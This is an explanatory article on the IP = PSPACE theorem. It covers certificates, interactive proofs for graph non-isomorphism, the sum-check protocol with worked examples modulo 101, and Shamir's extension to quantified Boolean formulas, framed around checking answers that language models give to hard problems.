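# IP = PSPACE and the checking of hard answers from language models

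## Finding an answer, checking an answer, and proof by questioning

IP = PSPACE is a theorem in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time, memory and other resources they take to solve. It concerns a *prover*, which has unlimited computing power and may lie, and a *verifier*, which has little computing power and relies only on its own program and coin tosses. The theorem, which Adi Shamir announced in December 1989, states that by questioning the prover, the verifier can check the answers to exactly those problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation would outlast the universe. Ordinary people who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in something like the verifier's position. They receive answers to problems they could not have solved, from a system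 whose workings they cannot follow.

Suppose a hospital manager asks a language model for a month's rota for forty nurses that satisfies a page of rules about who may work when. The model replies that no such rota exists. If it had produced one, she could have checked it against each rule within an hour, without having to trust the model. With no rota to check, she can ask for the reasoning and get a fluent paragraph, or ask again and get the same reply, but she still cannot tell whether the model ruled out every possible rota or only tried a few that failed.

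*E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, a 1990 paper by Babai, illustrates this predicament with a fable. King Arthur orders the magician Merlin to pair off 150 knights and 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible and has his servants start carrying in all 150! possible pairings (a number with 263 digits), each with its flaw marked, but Arthur refuses to wait. Merlin then learns of a theorem that whenever no such pairing exists, some group of knights together like fewer ladies than there are knights in the group. He points to 79 knights who like only 78 ladies, the court astronomer checks the list, and Arthur gives up the plan. Next the king wants a seating plan for the Round Table in which no knight sits beside an enemy. Merlin sees that this is impossible too, but he knows of no similar obstacle to point to, and he goes to prison.

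### What a certificate can settle

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million when n = 100. One that tries every setting of 100 on-off choices needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, that would take some 40 trillion years. Complexity theorists write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and they treat being in P as a rough stand-in for being feasible to solve.

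The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers are easy to check. Every yes-answer must have a *certificate*, a string of polynomial length that a polynomial-time program can check. If the right answer is no, every string must fail the check. For example, "Is there a rota that meets these rules?" is in NP, and the certificate is the rota itself. Finding a rota may be very hard, but checking it doesn't require knowing how it was found.

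"No rota exists" is the opposite kind of claim, and problems of this kind make up the class coNP. The standard example concerns Boolean formulas, which join true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and the manager's rules can be translated into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a rota exists. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* notes that showing a formula to be unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP, and that researchers do not believe this problem has certificates of polynomial size. Nobody has proved that it doesn't, and a proof would also settle the most famous open question in the field by showing that P and NP differ. Some impossible rotas do have short proofs. If three wards each need a night nurse and only two nurses may work nights, one sentence is enough to show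 that no rota exists. But researchers doubt that any one kind of short certificate covers every impossible rota, in the way that Merlin's group of knights covers every impossible set of marriages.

### Counting, and games

The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of counting questions, such as how many rotas satisfy the rules, which ask for the number of certificates that pass some polynomial-time check. If no rota is possible, the count is zero, so a way of verifying counts would also deal with the manager's problem. The yes-or-no version in the course notes *Lecture Notes 22* is whether a formula has exactly k satisfying assignments. An MIT slide deck, *Lecture 11*, gives a claim of 2¹⁰⁰ − 13 solutions as an example. Nobody could read a list that long, and even if every line were correct, the list might have missed a solution.

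Games are harder still, as far as anyone knows. Suppose two players take turns setting a row of 100 switches to on or off, and the first player wins if the final settings make a formula true. Both players know the formula from the start. The first player can force a win exactly when there exists a first move such that for every reply there exists a next move, and so on down the row, that makes the formula true. A formula with "there exists" or "for all" in front of each variable is called a *quantified Boolean formula*. The obvious certificate for a forced win is a complete strategy, which has to cover everything the opponent might do. The opponent sets 50 switches, so the strategy must cover 2⁵⁰ lines of play, about a thousand trillion.

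Yet working out who wins the game takes very little memory. A program can follow one line of play to its end, note who won, back up a move, and try the alternative, reusing the same memory until it has searched the whole tree. This takes an astronomical amount of time, but at any moment the program stores only the current settings and a few notes for each switch. PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm solves with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it runs. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

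The classes nest in this order, where P^#P means the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could look up the answers to counting questions:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ P^#P ⊆ PSPACE

The class coNP also lies between P and P^#P, as does the polynomial hierarchy, which contains games like the one above but with a fixed number of turns. The symbol ⊆ allows for equality, and nobody has proved that any step in the chain is strict, or even that P differs from PSPACE. Almost everyone in the field expects all the steps to be strict. The subject of this report depends on that expectation, because if P equalled PSPACE, the verifier could work out every answer alone and would not need a prover. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson state openly in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that they assume the verifier cannot do this.

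### Proofs that need a conversation

A certificate is a proof in the ordinary written sense. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners can interrupt with questions. Someone writing a proof down has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer only has to answer the ones listeners ask.

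In an *interactive proof*, prover and verifier both see the claim and then exchange messages, at most polynomially many of them. The verifier runs in polynomial time, may toss coins, and ends by accepting or rejecting. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, there is a prover strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, then whatever strategy the prover follows, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

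IP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have such proofs. Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power and detailed knowledge of the verifier's program. The probabilities are taken only over the verifier's coin flips. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as the verifier's coins are fair.

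An error probability of 1/3 would be too high for use in a hospital, but the verifier can reduce it by running the protocol m times with fresh coins and taking the majority result. A false claim is accepted only if at least half the runs go wrong, and each does so with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover learned from earlier runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−m/18), so a thousand runs bring it below 10⁻²⁴. The constants 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention, and any fixed gap between them would define the same class.

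### Two graphs and a secret coin

A clear example comes from Goldreich and colleagues. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. To write a graph down, we number its points, which can be done in many ways. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. It is easy to certify that two graphs are isomorphic by giving such a renumbering. The claim that they are not isomorphic is another of the "none exists" type, and checking it by brute force means going through all n! renumberings of n points, which is more than 10¹⁸ for 20 points. In a lecture this January, *Complexity Theory*, Mennicke (2026) still describes non-isomorphism as having no apparent short certificate.

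In the interactive proof, the verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs, randomly renumbers its points, and sends the result to the prover. The prover names the graph it thinks the verifier chose, and the verifier accepts if the answer is right.

Suppose graph A is a hexagon and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with every point on two lines, but they are not isomorphic. Say the coin picks B and the verifier sends the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2. A prover who looks for triangles finds one in the points 1, 4 and 6, and answers B. The verifier could have found that triangle too. With two graphs of ten thousand points and no visible difference, it might not be able to tell them apart, but it could just as easily toss the coin, shuffle the points and compare the reply with the coin.

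Now suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are hexagons with different numberings. Randomly shuffling the numbers on either hexagon is equally likely to produce any numbering. The message therefore contains no information about the coin flip, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has.

| Rounds | Chance that a lying prover gets every reply right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
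| 10 | 1/1,024 (about 0.1 per cent) |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 (about one in a million) |

An honest prover never fails, so the verifier can reject at the first wrong reply and doesn't need a majority vote. Two rounds reduce the soundness error to 1/4, below the 1/3 that the definition allows. *Interactive proofs* compares the protocol to a blind tasting in which someone who can tell two colas apart convinces someone who cannot.

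This kind of proof would teach the manager nothing about *why* the graphs differ. It also leaves no record that would convince anyone else. The verifier knew all along which graph each shuffled copy came from, so it could have made up a list of shuffled graphs with the right reply beside each. The replies are convincing only to whoever tossed the coins, or to someone who trusts that person to have kept the results secret.

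The verifier's coin does not have to be secret, even though a prover who saw it here could simply report it. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any interactive proof can be converted, by adding two messages, into one in which the verifier sends only random bits until it gives its verdict. For graphs, the verifier tests the size of a set, namely all numbered graphs that are isomorphic to A or to B. If neither graph has any symmetry, this set has 2·n! members when A and B differ and n! when they are the same (a small adjustment takes care of symmetric graphs). The verifier announces a random hash function, which assigns each member a value, and a random target value. The prover must then produce a member that hashes to the target, along with the renumbering that shows it belongs to the set. The larger set is noticeably more likely to contain such a member. If p is the larger size divided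 by the number of possible hash values, *Interactive proofs* gives a success rate of at least 3p/4 when the graphs differ and at most p/2 when they do not, and the verifier can tell the two rates apart by repeating the test.

### Why the verifier needs coins

Without coins, interactive proofs can settle only the problems in NP. Each question the verifier asks then depends only on the claim and the earlier answers, so the prover can run the verifier's program in advance, work out every question, and write out the entire conversation. That transcript is a certificate, because anyone can check in polynomial time that each question is the one the program would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. So whether the prover is Merlin or a language model, follow-up questions that are fixed beforehand or generated by a fixed rule let a questioner settle no more problems than asking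 once for a written proof would.

The small chance of error has to stay as well. If a protocol never accepted a false claim, however its coins fell, then one accepting conversation, written down with its coin flips, would be a certificate, and the problem would be in NP. Goldreich and colleagues note that removing the error from their own protocol would also show that graph non-isomorphism has short certificates.

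Coins without a prover do not achieve much either, because they leave the verifier with an ordinary randomised algorithm. *Interactive proofs* reports good reasons to think that such algorithms solve nothing of significance beyond P. The length of the conversation also matters. Babai proved that any fixed number of messages can be reduced to two. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos then showed that such short exchanges cannot handle all of coNP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which few researchers expect. A protocol that could prove any impossible rota impossible would therefore need more messages for larger rotas.

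### From 1985 to December 1989

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and Babai did so independently the same year. The first group came from cryptography, and Beame's lecture notes describe their definition as a means to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a fact while revealing nothing else. Their first example works like the one with graphs, except that the verifier disguises numbers. It sends either a random square modulo m or such a square multiplied by the number in question, and the prover has to tell which. Babai wanted to extend NP modestly to cover some problems about groups of matrices, and his original definition let the prover see the verifier's coin flips. He called the two parties Arthur and Merlin, and those names are still used.

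For four years the new proofs looked only a little stronger than the old ones. Babai admits that he thought it plausible that IP did not even contain coNP. Lance Fortnow and Sipser had given evidence for this by constructing an oracle, a black box that both parties may consult, with which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. Any proof that IP contains coNP would therefore have to use a method that fails when such an oracle is available, and almost no method known then did.

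On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends an interactive proof for a counting problem, the permanent of a matrix, but it needed several provers whom the verifier questions separately. By 11 December, Fortnow, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff in Chicago, working with Nisan, had reduced the number of provers to one. Two days later they circulated the result that everything in P^#P has an interactive proof. Their method, in the streamlined form now called the sum-check protocol, applies to both the manager's rota and Merlin's seating plan. In the fable, Merlin reads the e-mail and writes to Arthur, offering to convince him with confidence 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ that the number of good seating plans is zero. Babai estimates that at least a dozen people were by then racing to get from counting to PSPACE. On 26 December, within a month of Nisan's e-mail, Shamir sent a message with the subject line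 "IP=PSPACE".

IP = PSPACE is the theorem that a yes-or-no problem has an interactive proof if and only if some algorithm solves it using memory polynomial in the length of the input. An interactive proof here has a randomised polynomial-time verifier, completeness at least 2/3 and soundness error at most 1/3.

The definition of an interactive proof requires proofs only for yes-answers, and Goldreich and colleagues had warned that a proof system for a problem need not yield one for its opposite. PSPACE is symmetric, because a program that can work out an answer in limited memory can also output the reverse. The theorem therefore gives interactive proofs for both "the first player can force a win" and "the first player cannot", and for both "a rota exists" and "no rota exists". How much this adds to written certificates depends on the gap between NP and PSPACE, which is unproved. That is presumably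 why Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, a popular account of the field, writes that interactive proofs "seem" much more powerful.

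## Checking a count without counting: the sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a count, such as the hospital manager's claim that zero rotas satisfy the rules, in time polynomial in the length of the rules, however many rotas are possible. The verifier turns the rules into a polynomial, then questions the prover about it at points that don't correspond to any rota.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

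*Arithmetisation* replaces a Boolean formula with a polynomial that has the same value wherever the variables are 0 (false) or 1 (true). If a and b are the polynomials for two parts of a formula, the rules are:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a;
- "a and b" becomes ab;
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

The first rule swaps 0 and 1, and the product in the second is 1 only when both factors are 1. In the third, a + b alone would give 2 when both parts are true, which would make a count wrong. Subtracting ab brings the value back to 1. In the Penn State course notes *The sum-check protocol*, Wu writes "or" as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which expands to the same polynomial and expresses "or" as "not both false".

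Take the formula (x or y) and (not x or z). The first bracket becomes x + y − xy. The second becomes (1 − x) + z − (1 − x)z, which simplifies to 1 − x + xz. The whole formula is therefore

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz).

If x is false, y must be true and z can be either true or false. If x is true, z must be true and y can be either. That makes four satisfying assignments. The polynomial g is 1 at those four and 0 at the other four, so its sum over all eight is 4. For any formula, the sum of its polynomial over all 0/1 inputs is the number of satisfying assignments.

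To evaluate g at a point, the verifier puts the numbers into the innermost brackets and works outwards. This avoids multiplying the brackets out, which could produce an enormous number of terms for a long formula. The degrees also stay low, because each appearance of a variable in the formula adds at most 1 to the polynomial's degree in that variable. Here x appears twice and y and z once each, so g has degree 2 in x and degree 1 in y and in z. Quantifiers would make the degrees grow much faster.

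The polynomial is also defined at inputs where the formula is not. Setting x to 5 makes no sense in the formula, but g(5, 7, 10) is an ordinary number. The results of December 1989 relied on these extra values, which is why the oracle of Fortnow and Sipser did not rule them out. A black box that gives true-or-false answers to true-or-false inputs can't be evaluated at x = 5, but a verifier that has the written formula can arithmetise it. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) believed theirs was the first result to go against a published oracle.

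### Why a random point exposes a difference

Suppose two formulas in 100 variables disagree at only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Someone who tries assignments at random will almost certainly never find the one where they disagree. But the corresponding polynomials disagree at nearly every point, if there are enough points to choose from.

A *finite field* is a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules of algebra. The simplest example is the set of numbers 0, 1, ..., p − 1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p.

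In any field, two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree on at most d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and they agree exactly where it is zero. If the difference is zero at r, it equals (X − r) times a polynomial of degree one lower. A product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is, so any other zero must also be a zero of that lower-degree polynomial. Factoring out each zero lowers the degree by one, so there can be at most d of them. The bound can fail when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 8, for example, the polynomial X² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

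The two polynomials therefore agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, as Katz states it in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, gives the same bound for two different polynomials in any number of variables, provided their total degree is at most d.

The verifier can't replace the prover by evaluating g at one random point and checking whether the result is zero, because a formula with no solution can still give a nonzero polynomial. For example, "x and not x" becomes x(1 − x), which is 0 at both 0 and 1 but −20 at 5. The verifier needs the sum of g over the 0/1 points, and with n variables that sum has 2ⁿ terms.

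### The protocol

Prover and verifier both have a polynomial g in n variables, with degree at most dᵢ in the i-th variable, and a claimed total C₀ for its sum over all 0/1 inputs. They then go through n rounds. In round i:

1. The prover sends a polynomial pᵢ(X) in one variable. An honest prover finds it by fixing the first i − 1 variables at the random values r₁, ..., rᵢ₋₁ from earlier rounds, leaving the i-th variable as X, and summing g over all 0/1 settings of the rest.
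2. The verifier rejects if pᵢ has degree above dᵢ, or if pᵢ(0) + pᵢ(1) differs from the current claim Cᵢ₋₁.
3. Otherwise the verifier draws rᵢ at random from the field and sends it to the prover. The new claim is Cᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ).

After the last round every variable has a random value. The verifier computes g(r₁, ..., rₙ) itself and accepts if the result equals Cₙ.

An honest prover with a true claim always passes. Its polynomial's value at 0 is the part of the sum where the next variable is 0, and its value at 1 is the rest, so the two values add up to the current claim.

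The random value keeps the verifier's work from doubling with each variable. To check a sum directly, the verifier would have to check the half with x = 0 and the half with x = 1, then the two halves of each of those, and so on up to 2ⁿ pieces. In the protocol, a single polynomial covers both halves, and the verifier replaces the two claims about them with one claim about a random value of x. Lund and colleagues describe their technique as reducing the value of a polynomial at two given points to its value at one new point.

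The protocol was first used on the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s. If the rows are Arthur's knights, the columns are the ladies, and a 1 marks a couple who like each other, the permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. Expanding along the first row turns one claim about an N-by-N table into N claims about smaller tables, which the verifier then merges two at a time. To merge claims about tables C and D, the verifier asks the prover for the permanent of C + X(D − C) as a polynomial in X, checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims, and continues with the table at a random X. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, later arithmetised formulas directly, so they no longer needed the permanent.

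### Three rounds, modulo 101

Suppose the field is the integers modulo 101 and the prover correctly claims that the formula above has 4 satisfying assignments. The steps are easier to follow if we wait until the end to reduce negative and large numbers modulo 101. For example, −18 and 83 are the same number modulo 101.

*Round 1.* The prover leaves x as X and adds up g over the four settings of y and z. The first bracket, summed over y = 0 and y = 1, gives 1 + X, and the second, summed over z, gives 2 − X. The prover multiplies these and sends 2 + X − X². The verifier checks that the degree is 2, as allowed, and that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 2 + 2 = 4. It then draws 5, where the polynomial equals 2 + 5 − 25 = −18. The prover must now defend the claim that g(5, y, z) sums to −18 over the four settings of y and z.

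In round 2, the prover sends −15 + 12Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −3, which add up to −18. The verifier draws 7, so the new claim is −15 + 84 = 69.

*Round 3.* The prover sends 92 − 115Z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 92 and −23, which add up to 69. The verifier draws 10, and the new claim is 92 − 1150 = −1058.

The verifier then puts the three random values into the original brackets:

g(5, 7, 10) = (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 5 + 50) = −23 × 46 = −1058.

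The two numbers match, so the verifier accepts. It has evaluated g once, instead of the eight times that counting would take. The protocol is not worth using for three variables, but with a hundred variables the verifier would still evaluate g only once, while counting would take 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

### A prover that claims five

Now suppose the prover claims that there are 5 satisfying assignments. If it sent the true polynomial, 2 + X − X², the verifier would reject, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. So it sends 2 + 2X − X² instead. This polynomial passes the first test because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and its degree is 2.

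The false polynomial minus the true one is X, so the two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier draws 0, both polynomials give 2, so the new claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on without the lie being caught. If the verifier draws any of the other 100 values, the prover is left with another false claim. For example, if the verifier draws 5 again, the false polynomial gives 2 + 10 − 25 = −13, while the true sum is −18.

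To pass the second test, the prover now needs a polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −13. One that works is −15 + 17Y, which agrees with the true −15 + 12Y only at Y = 0. With the same random values as before, the rest goes like this:

| Round | Random value | True polynomial | Its value | Prover's polynomial | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 + X − X² | −18 | 2 + 2X − X² | −13 |
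| 2 | 7 | −15 + 12Y | 69 | −15 + 17Y | 104 |
| 3 | 10 | 92 − 115Z | −1058 | 92 − 80Z | −708 |

The prover has passed the tests in all three rounds, but its last claim is −708 and the verifier computes −1058. Modulo 101 these are 100 and 53, so the verifier rejects.

### The soundness error

The same thing happens with any false claim. If the current claim is false, the true polynomial would fail the test, so the prover must send a different one. The two have degree at most dᵢ and agree on at most dᵢ points, so the verifier's random value turns the false claim into a true one with probability at most dᵢ/|F|. If this happens in no round, the last claim is false and the verifier's own evaluation of g exposes it. Adding up the probabilities for the n rounds gives the bound in Katz's slides:

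soundness error ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ) / |F|.

In the example this bound is (2 + 1 + 1)/101 = 4/101, or about 4 per cent. The prover above could have done better by opening with 28 + 13X + 37X², whose values at 0 and 1 also add up to 5 modulo 101, and which agrees with the true polynomial at two points, 2 and 3. With the best lie in every round it would succeed with probability 1 − (99/101)(100/101)², or about 3.9 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact here.

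The verifier has to test the polynomial's degree as well as its sum. Modulo 101, X¹⁰⁰ is 1 for every X except 0. Without the degree test, a prover could send 3 + X − X² − X¹⁰⁰, which passes the sum test for a claim of 5 and agrees with the true polynomial at 100 of the 101 points.

The verifier can announce each random value openly, but only after the prover has committed to a polynomial for that round. Suppose the prover knew in advance that the first random value would be 5. It could then send 25 + 57X − X², which has degree 2, passes the test for a claim of 5, and has the same value as the true polynomial at X = 5, namely −18 modulo 101. Every later claim would be true, and the verifier would accept a false count.

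A larger field makes the error much smaller with little extra computation. The field of integers modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ elements, each of which fits in a single 64-bit word of computer memory. In that field the error for the example is at most 4/(2⁶¹ − 1), or less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If variables appear a million times in a formula, the sum of the degrees is at most a million and the error is still below one in two trillion. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a working program that uses this field for a related, more elaborate protocol. On the paper's main set of test formulas, the error bound never exceeded 10^(−8.9), or about one in 800 million, and k independent runs would reduce that bound to its k-th power.

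Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved completeness and soundness in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every inference. They did this because published proof systems had contained mistakes, including one whose stated cheating probability was too low. Their bound multiplies the number of variables by the total degree, which gives 12/101 for the example, but they note that using the degree in each variable separately gives a tighter bound. Their theorem covers only the protocol, so someone who programs it could still make a mistake, such as leaving out the degree test.

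### Proving that no solution exists

An arithmetised formula equals 0 or 1 at every 0/1 input, so no terms in the sum cancel, and the sum is zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. To prove that no rota exists, the prover claims a total of zero and runs the protocol with the verifier as before. For a claim of 2¹⁰⁰ − 13 solutions, the example in *Lecture 11*, only the starting number changes.

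The protocol checks the total only as an element of the field, so modulo 101, a formula with 101 solutions has a total of 0, the same as a formula with none. A prover could therefore "prove" that the formula had no solutions while giving only correct replies. Katz avoids this by choosing a prime larger than 2ⁿ, so that no nonzero count can become 0. The verifier doesn't have to find the prime itself. In Lund and colleagues' protocol for the permanent, the prover supplies a suitable prime with a short proof that it is prime.

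Suppose the manager's rota has a true-or-false variable for each combination of nurse, day and shift. With 40 nurses, 30 days and 3 shifts, that makes 3,600 variables. A prime above 2³⁶⁰⁰ has at least 1,084 digits, which is workable but clumsy. Couillard and colleagues point out that the verifier could instead pick a field at random after the prover has named the count, though their program does not yet support this. If the true count is not zero, it is at most 2³⁶⁰⁰, so at most 60 primes larger than 2⁶⁰ can divide it. There are more than 10¹⁶ primes between 2⁶⁰ and 2⁶¹, so a prime picked at random from that range has less than one chance in a hundred trillion of dividing the count and making it look like zero.

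Suppose the rules, written as a formula, mention those variables 100,000 times. The protocol takes 3,600 rounds, one for each variable. A polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 numbers to write down, and the degrees add up to at most 100,000, so the prover sends at most 103,600 numbers, less than a megabyte. The verifier tests each polynomial and evaluates the formula's polynomial once. It accepts a false claim of "no rota" with probability below one in ten trillion, including the risk from the choice of prime. The prover does most of the computation, which by the obvious method means adding up 2³⁶⁰⁰ values.

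The verifier makes almost no use of the manager's rules until the last step. Katz notes that the verifier needs only the degree bounds during the rounds, and at the end only a way to evaluate the polynomial at one random point. That evaluation checks the prover's claims against the actual rules. Without it, a prover could invent a polynomial in each round to fit the previous claim and never be caught.

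A rejection proves less than an acceptance. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of draft lecture notes, gives an example modulo 7 with f = x₁ + x₂, whose sum over the four 0/1 inputs is 4. The prover correctly claims 4 and answers the first round honestly. In the second round, with x₁ fixed at 5, it should send 5 + x₂ but sends 4x₂, which passes the sum and degree tests. At the random value 3 its polynomial gives 5, while the verifier computes f(5, 3) = 1 and rejects, although the original claim was true. Completeness guarantees that a true claim is accepted only if the prover follows the protocol. If the manager's verifier rejects a claim that no rota exists, she has learned that the prover went wrong somewhere, but not that there is a rota, which the prover could show simply by producing one.

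## From counting to every problem solvable in polynomial memory

The sum-check protocol can verify how many settings of 100 switches make a formula true, but not who wins a game in which two players set the switches in turn, one trying to make the formula true and the other false. The winner depends on an alternating chain of "there exists" and "for all", which a plain sum cannot express. Shamir extended the protocol to these quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs). This covers all of PSPACE, because a polynomial-time program can translate any instance of a problem solvable in polynomial memory into a QBF.

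### Why quantified formulas are enough

A running program's *configuration* at any moment is the contents of its memory and its place in the program. If the program uses polynomial memory, a configuration takes m bits to write down, where m is polynomial in the length of the input, so there are at most 2ᵐ configurations. A program that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat itself forever, so one that stops must do so in fewer than 2ᵐ steps. We can have the program clear its memory before it stops, so that only one configuration means "stopped with the answer yes". The program then answers yes exactly when it gets from its starting configuration to that one within 2ᵐ steps.

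Write Rₖ(A, B) for the statement that the program gets from configuration A to configuration B in at most 2ᵏ steps. An ordinary formula of polynomial length can express R₀(A, B), which says that B is either A itself or the next configuration after A, because the program's text fixes what one step does. (If a step could consult a black box, nobody could write this formula.) For longer runs, we can ask for a midpoint M:

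Rₖ(A, B) = there exists M such that Rₖ₋₁(A, M) and Rₖ₋₁(M, B).

This is correct but far too long. The shorter statement appears twice, so writing it out in full doubles the length at every level and ends with 2ᵐ copies of R₀. The remedy is to write the shorter statement once and use "for all" to apply it to both halves:

Rₖ(A, B) = there exists M such that for all C and D, if (C, D) is (A, M) or (M, B), then Rₖ₋₁(C, D).

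Each level now adds only a fixed multiple of m symbols, because M, C and D each stand for m true-or-false variables. A program whose configurations take a thousand bits may run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, yet its formula has only about three million variables. Lyuu (2006) credits Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer with the 1973 result that QBF is *complete* for PSPACE, meaning that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it.

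The formula also describes a game, and *IP = PSPACE* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) builds its proof of the theorem around it. To support the claim that the program gets from A to B, one player names a midpoint, and the other picks a half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single step is left, which anyone can check.

The verifier can't effectively play the disputing side against the prover, because it doesn't know which half of a claimed run is false. Suppose the prover claims a run that does not exist and always names a midpoint that makes one half true and the other false. A clever opponent would dispute the false half every time and end at an impossible step. A verifier that picks halves at random reaches such a step with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is too small to be useful.

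Christos Papadimitriou had studied such contests, against an opponent who moves at random, under the name "games against nature". Babai and Moran (1988) report that these games capture PSPACE if any winning chance above one half counts as a yes, even by a margin too small to detect. But an interactive proof needs a wide gap between the chances for true and false claims. Arithmetisation provides this gap by making a random challenge almost as effective as a well-chosen one.

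### Quantifiers as arithmetic

Let P be a polynomial that is 0 or 1 whenever its variables are. "For all x" means that the formula holds at x = 0 and at x = 1, and "there exists x" means that it holds at one or the other. The rules for "and" and "or" therefore give:

- "for all x" becomes P(0)P(1);
- "there exists x" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)).

Applying these from the innermost quantifier outwards leaves a single number, which is 1 if the QBF is true and 0 if it is false. A large count could be 0 modulo a small prime, but 1 never is, so the field only has to be large enough to keep the error small. The prover claims 1 to prove that the first player can force a win, or 0 to prove that the first player cannot.

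The prover and verifier could now try to remove the quantifiers one at a time, as the sum-check protocol does with sums. The obstacle is that each quantifier multiplies two copies of a polynomial, which can double the degree in every remaining variable. This happens even when the formula never uses the quantified variable. For example, putting "for all y" in front of the formula "x" turns the polynomial x into x · x = x². After a hundred such quantifiers, it is x to the power 2¹⁰⁰.

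A larger field would restore the soundness bound, but Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, points out that completeness fails too. A polynomial of such a degree can have exponentially many terms, which the verifier has no time to read, so even an honest prover could not convince it. In Mittmann's account, Shamir had to overcome this difficulty. His published proof, Shamir (1992), *IP = PSPACE*, first rewrites the formula with extra copies of its variables, so that at most one "for all" separates a variable's quantifier from any place the variable appears.

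A three-page note printed directly after Shamir's paper, Shen (1992), also titled *IP = PSPACE*, gives a simpler cure. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing every power of x by plain x changes nothing at the two values that matter. *Linearising* P in x does exactly this, and it amounts to drawing the straight line through the values at 0 and 1:

linearised P = (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1).

Linearisation turns x to the power 2¹⁰⁰ into x. The protocol treats it as an operator, like the two quantifiers. Reading from left to right, we follow each quantifier with one linearisation for its variable and one for each earlier variable. A formula with n variables then has n(n + 3)/2 operators in all. The solver by Couillard and colleagues also linearises around each "and" and "or", so that no polynomial has a degree above 2.

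### Five rounds, modulo 101

Take the formula "for all x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". It says that whatever x is, some y differs from it, which is true. The part after the quantifiers becomes

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy),

and the prover's claim, with the linearisations in place, is

(for all x)(linearise x)(exists y)(linearise x)(linearise y) P(x, y) = 1.

The honest prover works this out from the innermost operator outward. Multiplying out P and linearising in y gives x + y − 2xy, which is already linear in x. Applying "exists y" gives 1 − x + x², linearising in x gives 1, and applying "for all x" gives 1 × 1 = 1.

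The verifier removes the operators from left to right, one per round. In each round, the prover sends the polynomial the operator applies to, with one variable left open and any others set to their current random values. The verifier applies the operator to this polynomial and compares the result with the current claim. It then draws a new random value for the open variable, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next claim. *IP, PH, and PSPACE* (Beame and Lowd, 2004) gives the test for each operator, and in this example the tests come out as follows.

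| Operator | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's test | Random value | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for all x | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | x = 3 | 1 |
| linearise x | 1 − x + x² | (1 − 3) × 1 + 3 × 1 = 1 | x = 4 | 13 |
| exists y | 4 − 7y | 1 − (1 − 4)(1 + 3) = 13 | y = 2 | −10 |
| linearise x | 2 − 3x | (1 − 4) × 2 + 4 × (−1) = −10 | x = 6 | −16 |
| linearise y | 6 − 41y + 30y² | (1 − 2) × 6 + 2 × (−5) = −16 | y = 3 | 153 |

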